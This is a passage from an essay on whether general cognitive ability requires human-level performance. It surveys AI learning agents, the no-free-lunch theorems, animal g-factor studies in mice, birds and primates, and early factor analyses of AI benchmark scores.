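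| Tiger | listen for a tiger, then open the other door | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | the same, but listen sitting down and stand up to open the door | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | find one corner when every cell looks the same | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 0.25 |
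| Kuhn poker | play poker with a deck of three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

The rewards are on different scales, so we can't compare the rows. In tic-tac-toe, a win is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 0.67 per move. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is one-eighteenth of a chip per round, or just under 0.06.

A person could hardly do better than the agent's final scores, but the agent is extremely weak in how fast it learns. Its half a million moves of tic-tac-toe would take a person 29 days without sleep at five seconds a move, while most children get the idea in an afternoon. Whether we call this agent subhuman therefore depends on whether we are grading its skill or its learning speed.

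A ninth problem was much harder. The agent played a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which it could sense only the walls next to it, the smell of nearby food, and whatever lay in its direct line of sight. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

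There are good reasons not to overstate the agent's range. Veness and colleagues chose separate settings for each problem, including how much history the agent used and how many steps it planned ahead, and it learned each problem from scratch. When they replaced its planner with a much cruder one, the scores barely changed on seven of the eight small problems. Only extended tiger needed much planning, and there the average score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They also say it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, through which people learn most of what they know.

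### No free lunch

All these methods prefer simple explanations. The no-free-lunch theorems show that such a preference gives no advantage on average if all possibilities are equally likely. Suppose three lamps in a row are each on or off, and we have to guess the third after seeing the first two. There are eight possible arrangements. For any state of the first two lamps, the third is on in one arrangement and off in the other. The rule "guess the same as the second lamp" is therefore right in four of the eight arrangements, and so is "guess the opposite". If the arrangements are equally likely, each of the sixteen possible rules is right half the time.

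A rule loses as much in worlds where lamps tend to differ as it gains in worlds where they tend to match. So no learner can be perfectly general, in the sense of doing well in every possible world.

A learner can still be very broad in a world like ours. If neighbouring lamps match three-quarters of the time, the first rule is right 75% of the time and the second only 25%. Our world is full of such regularities. Objects usually stay where we left them, nearby places have similar weather, and bread that fed us yesterday will feed us today. A learner that expects these regularities can do well at cooking, navigation and law, and will fail mostly in chaotic worlds unlike ours.

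The theorems also don't determine how strong a broad learner has to be. Averaged over every possible arrangement of the lamps, a brilliant guesser and a coin toss do equally well, so human-level performance has no meaning by that measure. On only the problems our world contains, some learners do better than others, and a learner could expect the right regularities everywhere but still make poor use of them.

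### Are these programs broad enough?

None of the programs comes near the human range. GPS relies on a person to describe each problem in the right form, which is often the hard part. Levin search needs an answer it can check, and the agent from Veness and colleagues needs a very small world. A sceptic can reasonably call each one a narrow system with a general-sounding description. They are still evidence against the claim that whatever makes a procedure apply to everything must also make it strong, because in GPS and Levin search it comes closer to making the procedure weak.

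The slow copy of a human mind would be broad enough, but nobody has built one. If such a copy is possible, and if normal time limits are part of the human standard, then the strict claim about cognition is false. A defender could argue instead that breadth requires roughly human *quality* of thought, whatever its speed. The arguments from capacity and shared work support some minimum quality, but one closer to that of a small child or a new apprentice than to that of a competent adult. No one has proved that the human range is attainable at that minimum, so this version of the claim remains open, though it has little support.

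The practical claim is more plausible, because lifetimes are short. A mind that learns a thousand separate kinds of task in twenty years spends about a week on each. A mind that learns ten times more slowly needs more than two months for each, so it learns only a hundred kinds in the same time. Breadth and strength will therefore tend to go together in any creature that has to learn within one life, even if nothing about thinking requires it.

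Machines can escape this limit. A thousand copies of the slow learner could each study one kind of task for two months and then pool what they had learned, if their design allowed it. The combined system would cover the full range of tasks in a fraction of the time, but it would still learn slowly when given a task none of the copies had studied.

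## Do individual animals show general cognitive ability?

Mice perform far below human level, so if they use one general ability to learn mazes, smells and dangers, then at least a modest form of general ability can exist without human-level performance. Researchers have looked for such an ability by giving many animals of one species the same set of tests, called a *test battery*, and checking whether the scores correlate as they do in people.

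### A test battery for mice

Much of this work comes from Louis Matzel and his colleagues, who have given the same five tasks to successive groups of mice. *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), lists the tasks. Each mouse learns to fear a signal that precedes something unpleasant, to avoid something unpleasant by acting in time, to find its way through an enclosed maze, to tell smells apart, and to navigate a pool of water.

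The researchers record errors or times, and reverse the scores where lower is better. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of tasks across the mice, which gives ten correlations for five tasks. *Principal component analysis* condenses these by finding the weighted sum of the five scores on which the mice differ most. This sum is the first component, and a task's *loading* is its correlation with the sum. (Factor analysis is similar but is meant to exclude variation specific to one task.) According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, researchers often speak of g when every task loads positively on a single factor that explains more than 30% of the variation.

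The Matzel group's mice pass this test. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports that the first factor in the group's data accounted for 38–43% of the variation. One of the group's analyses covered 241 mice. Other mouse studies have been less clear. Charles Locurto and colleagues gave 60 mice a different battery and concluded that there was no g, because the first factor accounted for only 19% of the variation, though their analysis included measures of activity and stress.

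### Monkeys, pigeons, dogs and magpies

Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, a tamarin had to reach around a transparent barrier to get a piece of breakfast cereal. In another, it found food behind the same screen five times and then watched the experimenter put the food behind a different one. All 11 tasks loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings ran only from 0.25 to 0.54. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variation in each task that the factor accounted for, which ranged from 6% to 29%.

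The tamarins' estimated general ability correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a task in 64.5% of comparisons. Estimates fitted to random scores would also predict those scores better than chance, so Banerjee and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of random scores. Only about 2% of these sets gave more accurate predictions than the real data. Tamarins therefore probably have a general factor, but it is weak.

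The case for a general factor in pigeons depends on leaving out one task. Flaim and Blaisdell trained 22 birds on four touchscreen tasks. The pigeons learned which picture of food went with which picture of an animal, remembered the colour of a circle for up to eight seconds, adjusted to a rule that kept reversing, and pecked a lit circle quickly. Not all the correlations were positive. Speed grouped with picture learning, and memory grouped with adjusting to reversals, so the analysis produced two components of similar size, which explained 36% and 32% of the variance. Flaim and Blaisdell then left out the speed task because they couldn't separate decision time from movement time. The remaining measures all loaded positively on a first component that explained about 44% of the variance, but picture learning had a loading of 0.25 at most, and a second component remained.

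The pigeons were between 1 and 18 years old, and the older ones did worse on the second component. Age can make scores correlate even if the abilities are otherwise unrelated. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, checked for this in 129 dogs. Their first factor explained 30% of the common variance before they allowed for age and 28% after.

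The dogs' scores fell into two groups, one for persistence, problem solving and memory for hidden food, and one for learning what earned a reward. The two groups correlated at 0.47, and a model with a general factor above both fitted better than one that treated them as independent. With only two groups, however, a general factor is just another way of describing their correlation. Bognár and colleagues had also dropped measures that were unreliable or unrelated to the rest, which makes a general factor easier to find.

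In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) tested wild magpies in Western Australia on four tasks. The three physical tasks were learning which shade of a colour hid some cheese, remembering where cheese had been, and choosing the larger of two amounts. In the social task, a magpie watched a person hide the cheese under one of eight lids. Thirty-six birds completed all four. The first component explained 41% of the variation in their scores, but the social task had a loading of only 0.29 on it and dominated a second component. Blackburn and colleagues concluded that magpie cognition does not appear to rest on one general factor. In an earlier study of the same population, which used four physical tasks and no social one, the first component explained 65% of the variation.

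### How strong are the correlations?

Many of these percentages resemble the human figure, which Burkart and colleagues put at about 40% and Flaim and Blaisdell at about half. But the first component's share also depends on the number of tests. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, its share is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Four completely unrelated tests still give a first component of 25%, and an average correlation of 0.07 is enough to reach 30%. Human intelligence tests usually have 11 to 17 parts, so they need much stronger correlations to produce the same share. Real correlations are uneven, in which case the formula gives the highest average correlation that a given share allows:

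| | Individuals | Measures | First component | Average correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, typical test | large samples | about 14 | 40–50% | 0.35–0.46 |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 0.38 |
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% | 0.23 |
| Pigeons, without the speed task | 22 | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| Magpies, with the social task | 36 | 4 | 41% | 0.22 |

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They call this "relatively weak support" for general intelligence in animals. At 0.185, an animal's score on one task explains about 3% of the variation in its score on another. Yet in a battery of four tasks with this average correlation, the first principal component would explain at least 39%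 of the variation, and in a battery of five, at least 35%. Several of the published g factors are therefore about as large as we should expect from correlations this weak.

Small samples make the evidence less certain. A researcher would need about 227 animals for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.185 at the usual significance level. The pooled mouse sample is larger than that, but according to *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, studies of this kind typically test fewer than 20 individuals. In a sample of 20, unrelated tasks will often correlate at 0.2 or −0.2 by chance, and these chance correlations inflate the first component because principal component analysis finds the combination of scores that varies most. Blackburn and colleagues shuffled their magpies' scores 10,000 times to measure this effect. The average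 loading on the first component was 0.61 in the real data, just above 0.58, the top of the 95% interval for the shuffled data.

Unreliable tasks have the opposite effect and weaken the correlations we observe. If half the variation in each of two tasks is noise, the observed correlation is half the true one, so 0.185 could reflect a true correlation of 0.37, which is close to that in humans. Some results suggest a lot of noise. In the spatial memory task, the magpies searched better than chance after 72 hours but not after 24 or 48, and their scores added up all three searches. The pheasants in *A single factor explanation* often did well on one colour problem and not on another, even though the problems were very similar.

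Motivation can instead raise correlations, since a hungry or bold animal may try harder at every task rewarded with food. Blackburn and colleagues compared the magpies' scores with their weight, their foraging and how long they took to approach each task, and none of these predicted performance. Mice that explore more tend to have higher g, so exploration might explain why some do well on every task. But when researchers exposed young mice to a dozen unfamiliar environments, the mice explored more as adults and their g stayed the same.

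The average correlation is thus probably above zero and could be much higher than 0.185. Even a strong correlation would not show what causes it.

### Correlations without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can all correlate with one another even if no single ability is used in all of them. In his *sampling model*, the mind contains many small, independent processes, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they happen to draw on some of the same processes.

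Suppose a mouse has nine such processes, which vary independently and equally from mouse to mouse, and a task score is the sum of the six that the task uses:

| Task | Processes it uses |
|---|---|
| Maze | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Smells | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Avoidance | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |

Each task uses six processes and shares three of them with each of the other two tasks, so every pair of tasks correlates at 0.5. The first component explains 67% of the variation, more than in any of the animals above, and all three tasks load on it equally. But no process contributes to all three tasks, so the component correctly summarizes the correlations without corresponding to anything in the mouse.

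In the *mutualism model* of Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006), abilities start out independent and then help one another to develop. A young animal that pays attention well remembers more, for example, and one that remembers more knows what to attend to. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at the level it would have reached alone plus a tenth of the other:

attention = a + 0.1 × memory

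memory = m + 0.1 × attention

A mouse with a = 100 and m = 100 scores about 111 on both attention and memory. If a rises to 120 and m stays at 100, attention rises to 131 and memory to 113. In a population where a and m are unrelated and equally variable, attention and memory will correlate at about 0.20, slightly above the average correlation Poirier and colleagues found.

Mutualism connects breadth and level, since an improvement in one ability spreads to the others. Burkart and colleagues note that larger brains take longer to mature, which gives abilities more time to improve one another. But the equations work the same way if every number in them is ten times smaller, so they do not require any particular level of performance.

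Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch offer an even simpler explanation in a commentary published with the review by Burkart and colleagues. Random changes to a complicated system usually make it worse. A mutation that affects several cognitive abilities will therefore tend to harm all of them, and animals with more harmful mutations will do worse on every test. Arden and Zietsch predict that most animal species will have a g factor whether or not they have any general intelligence. As evidence, they cite a finding that people score lower on cognitive tests if they inherited more matching stretches of DNA from both parents, which lets harmful recessive variants take effect.

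In another commentary on the same review, Ruben Arslan and colleagues add that people's test scores also correlate with health and height. We would expect this if mutations affect the condition of the whole body, but a purely cognitive ability wouldn't obviously make anyone taller. They conclude that researchers should by default expect some correlation between abilities, rather than none, even in a mind made entirely of specialised parts.

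In the original review, Burkart and colleagues define general intelligence by reasoning and flexible behaviour. They do not treat a g factor alone as proof of it, and want independent evidence that the factor is associated with these abilities. There is some evidence of this in mice. Mice with higher g were better at working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item meant, and they searched a complicated maze more efficiently. Burkart and colleagues say that researchers have hardly begun to check this in primates and birds.

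These checks do not rule out mutations as the explanation, because a mouse with many harmful mutations could reason badly as well as learn slowly. A training experiment with 29 mice is harder to explain by mutations. Practice on working-memory tasks raised the mice's g, largely by improving their selective attention, and practice that required less attention had less effect. Practice does not repair mutations, so if the result is right, something that improves with training must contribute to several kinds of learning. It could be a single general ability, one of Thomson's shared processes, or an ability that helps the others, as in the mutualism model. Arslan and colleagues doubt that comparable training works in humans, where the evidence is disputed.

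It is also unclear whether g in mice is the same as g in people. Flaim and Blaisdell mention an early study in which children's success at learning which picture came with a reward was unrelated to their IQ. In mice and birds, equally simple learning does contribute to the general factor. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest the task is harder for animals because they have never seen anything like it, whereas schoolchildren have years of practice with similar material.

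### How pigeons fly

The Arbital entry on general intelligence compares studying g with studying how pigeons differ in flying skill. Suppose we time two hundred pigeons in a sprint, a climb and a long-distance flight, and the same birds do well in all three. We might trace the differences to parasites or the condition of their flight muscles. We could then predict which bird would win the next race, but we would not have learned how birds fly, because every pigeon in the sample has wings and so wings explain none of the differences.

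A g factor in mice similarly leaves out whatever all mice share, including whatever makes them able to learn at all. A thousand exact copies of one very versatile mind would have no g, because they would differ only by chance. A species with three fixed skills and no ability to learn others could have a strong g if illness weakened all three skills together. Banerjee and colleagues also distinguish how a mind is organised from how individuals differ. They suggest that a basic property of brain tissue could make several specialised systems work better or worse together.

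Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees a battery of physical and social tasks. The chimpanzees' scores formed two factors and the children's formed three, with no single general factor in either species. A later study of 99 chimpanzees, using most of the same tasks, did find a general factor. The children would later learn to read, count and argue, so the lack of a g factor in their scores can't mean that they lacked general ability.

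We should therefore be careful about negative results in other species too. The *'animal cognition' directory*, a bibliography on Gwern.net, lists a 2021 paper by Aellen and colleagues titled *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish*. A reliable negative result would be more of a problem for Arden and Zietsch, who expect harmful mutations to produce a g factor in most species, than for the idea that fish have some general ability. Arslan and colleagues complained in 2017 that no study with enough animals and suitable methods had yet failed to find g, which left nothing to compare the successes with.

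We can learn more about how animals think by changing something and measuring the effects than by ranking individuals on their performance. The training experiment with mice took this approach. It suggests that an animal far below human level uses some of the same mechanisms for several kinds of learning, which modestly supports the view that general mechanisms can be weak. But the tasks in the mouse battery are basic, and a mouse that succeeded at all of them would still have nothing like a human's range of abilities.

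Measuring that range would require a list of the kinds of problem a mouse can and can't learn to solve, including those that every mouse solves and those that no mouse solves. Test batteries leave out both, because a task on which all the animals get the same score can't correlate with anything. For example, Bognár and colleagues discarded some kinds of score if more than 70% of the dogs had the same one.

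## Do species differ on one scale or in separate abilities?

Some of those discarded tasks become useful again when we compare species, because a problem that every chimpanzee solves and no macaque does distinguishes two mind designs. We can then ask whether a species that does well at one kind of problem also does well at the rest. Researchers use *G* for the factor that summarises correlations across species, and *g* for the factor across individuals of one species.

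If G is strong, evolution has tended to raise many abilities together, and a mind design that is good at remembering hidden food will usually be good at using tools too. If G is weak, each species has its own strengths, and a design can gain one ability without the others.

### Ranking the primates

Psychologists have tested primates on the same few kinds of puzzle for a century, usually with two or three species at a time. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson combined these experiments in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (2006). They compared genera (groups of closely related species, such as all the macaques) and kept only studies that had tested different genera in nearly the same way. This left 24 genera and 30 procedures, which covered nine kinds of problem, including detours, tool use, sorting and memory for hidden food. In one experiment from 1932, two chimpanzees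 and two macaques watched someone put food in one container of each of eight pairs. After a delay, the chimpanzees chose the right container 87% of the time and the macaques 61%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Deaner and colleagues ranked the genera within each procedure and fitted a model to the rankings:

performance = overall ability of the genus + its special aptitude for that kind of problem + error

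Overall ability alone correctly predicted 194 of the 229 pairwise rankings, or 85%, whereas random guessing would get about half right. Adding the special aptitudes did not change the number. Great apes did significantly better than every other group. Burkart and colleagues at one point describe the 85% as a share of the variation, but it is a share of the rankings.

The figure also makes the model look better than it is, because Deaner and colleagues fitted the model to the same rankings that it then predicted. They left out social problems and used only procedures in which the genera differed, so the data contain few of the cases where apes and monkeys did equally well. Some rankings depend on very few animals. In one memory experiment, orangutans ranked first on the basis of a single animal.

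### Counting clever behaviour

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, used published reports of primate behavior rather than test scores. For 62 species, they counted reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, extracting hidden food (such as termites from a mound) and deceiving other members of the group. According to Woodley of Menie (2022), the reports came from more than 4,000 articles published over 75 years.

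One component explained 65% of the variation in the five measures, which implies that their average correlation was at most about 0.56. That limit is about three times the average of 0.185 that Poirier and colleagues found among individuals. Species with a higher G also had larger brains and tended to rank higher in Deaner and colleagues' comparison. Burkart and colleagues report similar correlations between innovation, tool use and learning in birds.

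Counts of innovation and tool use might correlate across species only because scientists study some species much more than others. Suppose they have published 1,000 articles on chimpanzees and 50 on a species of lemur, and that for each species, 2% of articles report an innovation and another 2% report tool use. Chimpanzees would then have 20 reports of each and the lemur one of each, so the counts would correlate even if the two species were equally inventive.

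Reader and colleagues therefore corrected the counts for research effort. In an earlier set of counts by Reader and Laland, the correction didn't remove the pattern in tool use. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, 96% of the recorded cases came from three genera: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins. After correction, these genera were still two to five standard deviations above the primate average.

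But we can't correct for what observers expect to see. Someone who watches a chimpanzee poke a stick into a hole expects tool use, and may pay less attention when a lemur does something odd. Reports of true imitation by marmosets are very rare, for example, yet laboratory tests have shown they can do it. Tool use is also an uncertain sign of general intelligence. Bonobos rarely use tools in the wild, but experiments have not shown that they are less intelligent than chimpanzees.

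### How separate skills can produce a G

Even perfect counts would leave open why the behaviours go together. In this imaginary example, evolution adds four unrelated skills, always in the same order:

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | no | no | no | no |
| Species B | yes | no | no | no |
| Species C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Species D | yes | yes | yes | no |
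| Species E | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If we score each yes as 1 and each no as 0, every pair of skills correlates positively, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.67. The first component explains 62.5% of the variation, which is close to the figure for real primates. Yet no species has a general ability. Species E is the broadest because it has more separate skills, like the switchboard with a thousand programs.

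Burkart and colleagues consider this possibility, which they call cumulative modularity, and think it unlikely because G correlates with brain size. But a species with more separate skills might need a larger brain to hold them, so the correlation doesn't rule the possibility out. The skills also don't have to evolve in a fixed order. Living in large groups might favour several abilities at once, so species that live this way would tend to have all of them. Banerjee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the correlations across primate species reflect shared mechanisms. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, go further and call general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a trait of a mind.

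### Seven species and four kinds of task

Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Deaner and Reader. They analysed individual results from 99 animals of seven species on 17 tasks. They sorted the tasks into four domains, and different species did especially well in different domains:

| Domain | One of the tasks | Species that did especially well |
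|---|---|---|
| Support | pull the cloth with food on it, not the one with food beside it | spider monkeys |
| Transposition | keep track of food under a cup as the cups change places | chimpanzees and bonobos |
| Inhibition | reach for food through a hole, not straight at a transparent panel | orangutans |
| Memory | find food under one of three cups after 30 minutes | chimpanzees and bonobos |

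Great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall. Differences between species that held across all domains accounted for 17% of the variation, and differences specific to a domain accounted for another 17%. The remaining 66% was error, which is unsurprising because several tasks gave each animal three trials or fewer.

These figures are closer to those of Reader and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions are to each other. If half of the systematic variation is common to all the domains, species' underlying abilities in any two domains will correlate at 17 ÷ (17 + 17), or 0.5. Reader and colleagues' counts of behaviour implied a correlation of at most 0.56. A correlation of 0.5 is strong enough to produce a clear G across dozens of species, but ability in one domain then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in another, so a spider monkey can easily be outstanding with cloths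 and ordinary elsewhere. Both estimates are rough, and Amici and colleagues had only seven species.

The choice of species may also make the shared part of the variation look smaller than it is across all primates. The seven species in this study were among the better performers in Deaner and colleagues' ranking, and none were lemurs or other prosimians. Similarly, height and weight correlate well across all adults, but much less among people between 175 and 180 centimetres tall.

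Amici and colleagues also warn that six people ran the experiments and four of them collected data from only one domain. A species might seem to have a special strength in memory because the person who tested its memory was better at keeping the animals calm. To check for this, they analysed the three monkey species separately, because one person had tested all three. Differences specific to a domain still accounted for 13% of the variation.

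### Children and chimpanzees

The clearest evidence for separate abilities comes from comparing humans with other apes. In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues published the average scores of two-and-a-half-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 physical and social tasks. On the physical tasks, which concern space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, and the chimpanzees and orangutans each got about half that.

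In one social task, the subject had to watch an adult get something out of a plastic tube and then do the same. Children usually copied the adult, while apes tended to try breaking the tube or using their teeth. If species differed only in overall ability, the children should have either matched the chimpanzees on both halves of the battery or outperformed them on both.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since humans ran all the tests and only the children were tested by their own species. Chimpanzees might do better at reading the gestures of other chimpanzees. But unless this explains the whole gap, two species can differ greatly in one group of abilities while being nearly equal in another.

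The children led in learning from other people, which is also an unusual ability because it is rather specialised yet can greatly increase the range of things a person can do. Someone who learns well from others can acquire cooking, law and boat-building from people who already know them. Two-and-a-half-year-olds who are no better than chimpanzees with hidden food and quantities are already on their way to a human range of skills. Children's physical reasoning always improves beyond that level, so we can't say how far they would get if it didn't.

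### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

A chimpanzee named Ayumu seemed to beat humans at a memory test. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) had taught him the order of the numerals 1 to 9. In the test, five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and white squares soon covered them. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals were visible for only about a fifth of a second, he got about 80% of the trials right, while university students got about 40%.

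Ayumu had far more practice than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people who practised the task became about as accurate as he was. So the result no longer shows that chimpanzees have better memories than people, though it is still impressive for a young chimpanzee. Even if chimpanzees were better at this task, an overall comparison would barely change, because people would still do better at almost everything else.

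### Do non-human vertebrates differ at all?

The psychologist Euan Macphail had a similar doubt about nearly every claim that one species is cleverer than another. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), he argued that researchers had not ruled out the hypothesis that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent. Suppose a fish takes longer than a rat to learn that food is now behind the blue door instead of the red one. The fish might be less intelligent, but it might also be less hungry, more frightened or worse at telling those two colours apart.

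If Macphail was right, G across species measures something other than intelligence, and vertebrates have only two levels of intelligence to compare, ours and that of every other species. Deaner and colleagues designed their study partly to deal with this problem. Fear of the apparatus could explain why macaques did worse than chimpanzees on one task, but that explanation is less likely when chimpanzees also do better on tasks with bent wires, jars and hidden food, in different laboratories and decades. The researchers chose primates because most have good eyesight and reasonably skilful hands.

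This is a good reply for primates, although apes could still have an advantage that helps on every test, such as finer control of their fingers. Macphail's hypothesis is harder to reject across more distantly related groups, since nobody knows how to make a task equally natural for a trout and a gorilla.

### Ravens

Ravens are hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence follows the primate family tree. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 300 million years ago, and their brains lack the layered cortex of mammals. Simone Pika and colleagues (2020) adapted Herrmann's test battery for ravens and tested eight young birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old. By four months, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on tasks involving quantities, causes and social skills, but not on spatial tasks.

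Eight ravens are a small sample to compare with 138 apes. These ravens were also hand-raised, which may have made them unusually attentive to human gestures, and adapting the tasks for birds may have made them easier or harder. The result shows that some ravens can match apes on versions of these tasks, but researchers would need to test more birds, including some not raised by people, to show how typical these ravens are.

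The battery's results are also hard to interpret. Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues (2012) gave it to macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the great apes on most of it. Toddlers, monkeys and ravens all roughly match chimpanzees on many of the tasks. Perhaps Macphail was right and their abilities are similar, or perhaps the tasks are too easy to separate them. A seven-year-old and a novelist would get the same score on a spelling test of words like "cat". Only harder problems, or a longer period of learning, could distinguish the two explanations.

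### Octopuses, and programs that evolve

Octopuses are much more distantly related to us than ravens are, and their tool use evolved separately from ours. They also play and recognise individual people. Burkart and colleagues favour the explanation that general intelligence develops through learning from others during a long youth. If so, the way octopuses live should discourage intelligence. Most live alone and die young, and the mother is usually dead by the time her thousands of young are out in the world. If octopuses have some general ability, social learning can't be the only way to get it.

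Another possible route to broad ability is a varied and unpredictable environment, which rewards an animal for coping with whatever turns up. Engineers have seen a similar effect in *evolutionary algorithms*, which breed computer programs by copying the successful ones with small changes. These algorithms usually produce agents with only a few skills. In 2016, Christopher Stanton and Jeff Clune instead rewarded simulated agents for performing many different behaviours within one lifetime, and gave each agent a signal showing which behaviours would be new. The agents explored more and acquired more skills while keeping the old ones. Selection can therefore favour breadth directly, instead of producing it as a by-product of great skill at one thing.

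Nobody has placed the octopus on the same scale as primates, and it isn't clear that anyone could. Most of its neurons are in its arms, which taste what they touch, and a severed arm keeps exploring for a while.

### Can we separate a mind from its body?

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) say they think looking for one scale is a mistake. Psychologists who look for general intelligence in crows, apes and octopuses assume that all three could have evolved the same ability independently, as birds and bats both evolved wings. They then try to remove differences in eyes, hands and movement from the comparison. Barton and Barrett argue that no separate intelligence is left once these are removed, because thinking developed as part of how each kind of animal senses and acts. They also point out that researchers ask whether crows are "feathered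 apes" but never ask the equivalent question about humans, with crows as the standard.

Some of their evidence concerns tests that researchers treat as purely mental. In the A-not-B task, a baby repeatedly finds a toy in one place, watches someone hide it in another, and often still reaches for the old place. Many psychologists have concluded that the baby doesn't yet have a stable idea of the hidden object. But a baby who fails can pass after someone puts weights on its arms or stands it up. Amici and colleagues used a version of this task to measure inhibition in primates.

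Their other example is a magic trick in which a person pretends to pass food from one hand to the other. A monkey's ability to predict where the food will be depends on the kind of thumb its species has. Capuchins, which can grip between thumb and finger, tend to fall for the trick, while marmosets, which can't, usually aren't fooled. We would not expect this difference from a general ability to track objects alone.

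Barton and Barrett make a strong case against treating G as an amount of a substance that every brain contains. Their argument is weaker against comparisons of breadth, because breadth as defined here depends on which problems an animal can solve or learn to solve, whatever mechanism it uses. They accept that distantly related species can evolve similar behaviour. If a bird and an octopus can both learn to open a latch, we can count that towards the breadth of each without claiming that they think alike.

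Human abilities also seem less tied to the human body than this view implies. People evolved to walk on land, yet they learn to fly aircraft and prove theorems about ten-dimensional spaces. Barton and Barrett could answer that we do these things with hands, eyes, diagrams and instruments that fit our bodies. That may be true, but it would only explain how humans can have such a wide range of abilities.

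### Is any animal broad but subhuman?

Breadth clearly doesn't require human-level performance if a mind only has to be broader than a digging wasp's. The wasp measures a hole before it puts prey and a larva inside, and if something interrupts it at any stage, it starts the whole sequence again. Thousands of species meet this standard, including some insects, since honeybees learn a good deal. Dogs, ravens, macaques and octopuses can all adjust what they do when circumstances change, and all of them perform below humans on nearly everything.

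We could instead require that an animal learn to solve problems its species never faced in the wild. Wild chimpanzees never need to know that 4 comes before 7, but the chimpanzee Ayumu learned it. Pigeons learn to use touchscreens, and in one of the experiments that Deaner and colleagues collected, four of five chimpanzees learned within 100 trials to sort three kinds of object into three jars. Outside the laboratory, bird species that innovate more often are more likely to establish themselves in new places, and *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) reports robust evidence that innovation helps birds and mammals cope with changes in their environment. These animals have some generality even though they perform far below human level. But their generality is limited, and in the laboratory a human trainer chooses the problem, breaks it into steps and supplies the food.

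The hardest standard is learning whole fields that played no part in the species' evolution, where each skill builds on the last. Children who learn the order of the numerals go on to addition, fractions and algebra. Chimpanzees can learn the order of the numerals, and some can do small sums, but none has gone on to algebra. People meet this standard in many fields, and no other known animal meets it in even one.

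So animals are counterexamples to a necessary link only if modest breadth counts as general. We can't use them to test whether a human range of abilities requires human-level performance, because no animal has that range. A chimpanzee falls short of humans in both breadth and level, but we would expect that whether or not the two must go together. The correlations across primates, at around 0.5, modestly support the weaker claim that abilities tend to rise together in evolved minds.

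The most useful evidence would come from species between chimpanzees and humans. If their range had widened steadily while they still performed well below us, a threshold near human level would look unlikely. *Homo erectus* lived for well over a million years and may have been one such species, but we have only its bones, stone tools and a few other traces of how it lived.

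## Do abilities rise together across AI models?

Researchers can't test *Homo erectus*, but they can test hundreds of AI models, including weak ones. In these studies, each model takes the place of a person or a mouse, and its scores come from *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If models that do better at one kind of task usually do better at the others, breadth and level of ability may be linked, at least in AI as people now build it.

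### From three factors to one

The first studies tested models that are now old. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that scores on different tasks mostly correlated positively, at 0.56 on average, but that three factors described them better than one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, which could be due to chance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, so a single change in training may raise one ability and lower another. However, the sample was small and the three factors fitted the data poorly.

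*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample and found that every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors below the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) also found one large component, roughly a weighted average of all the scores.

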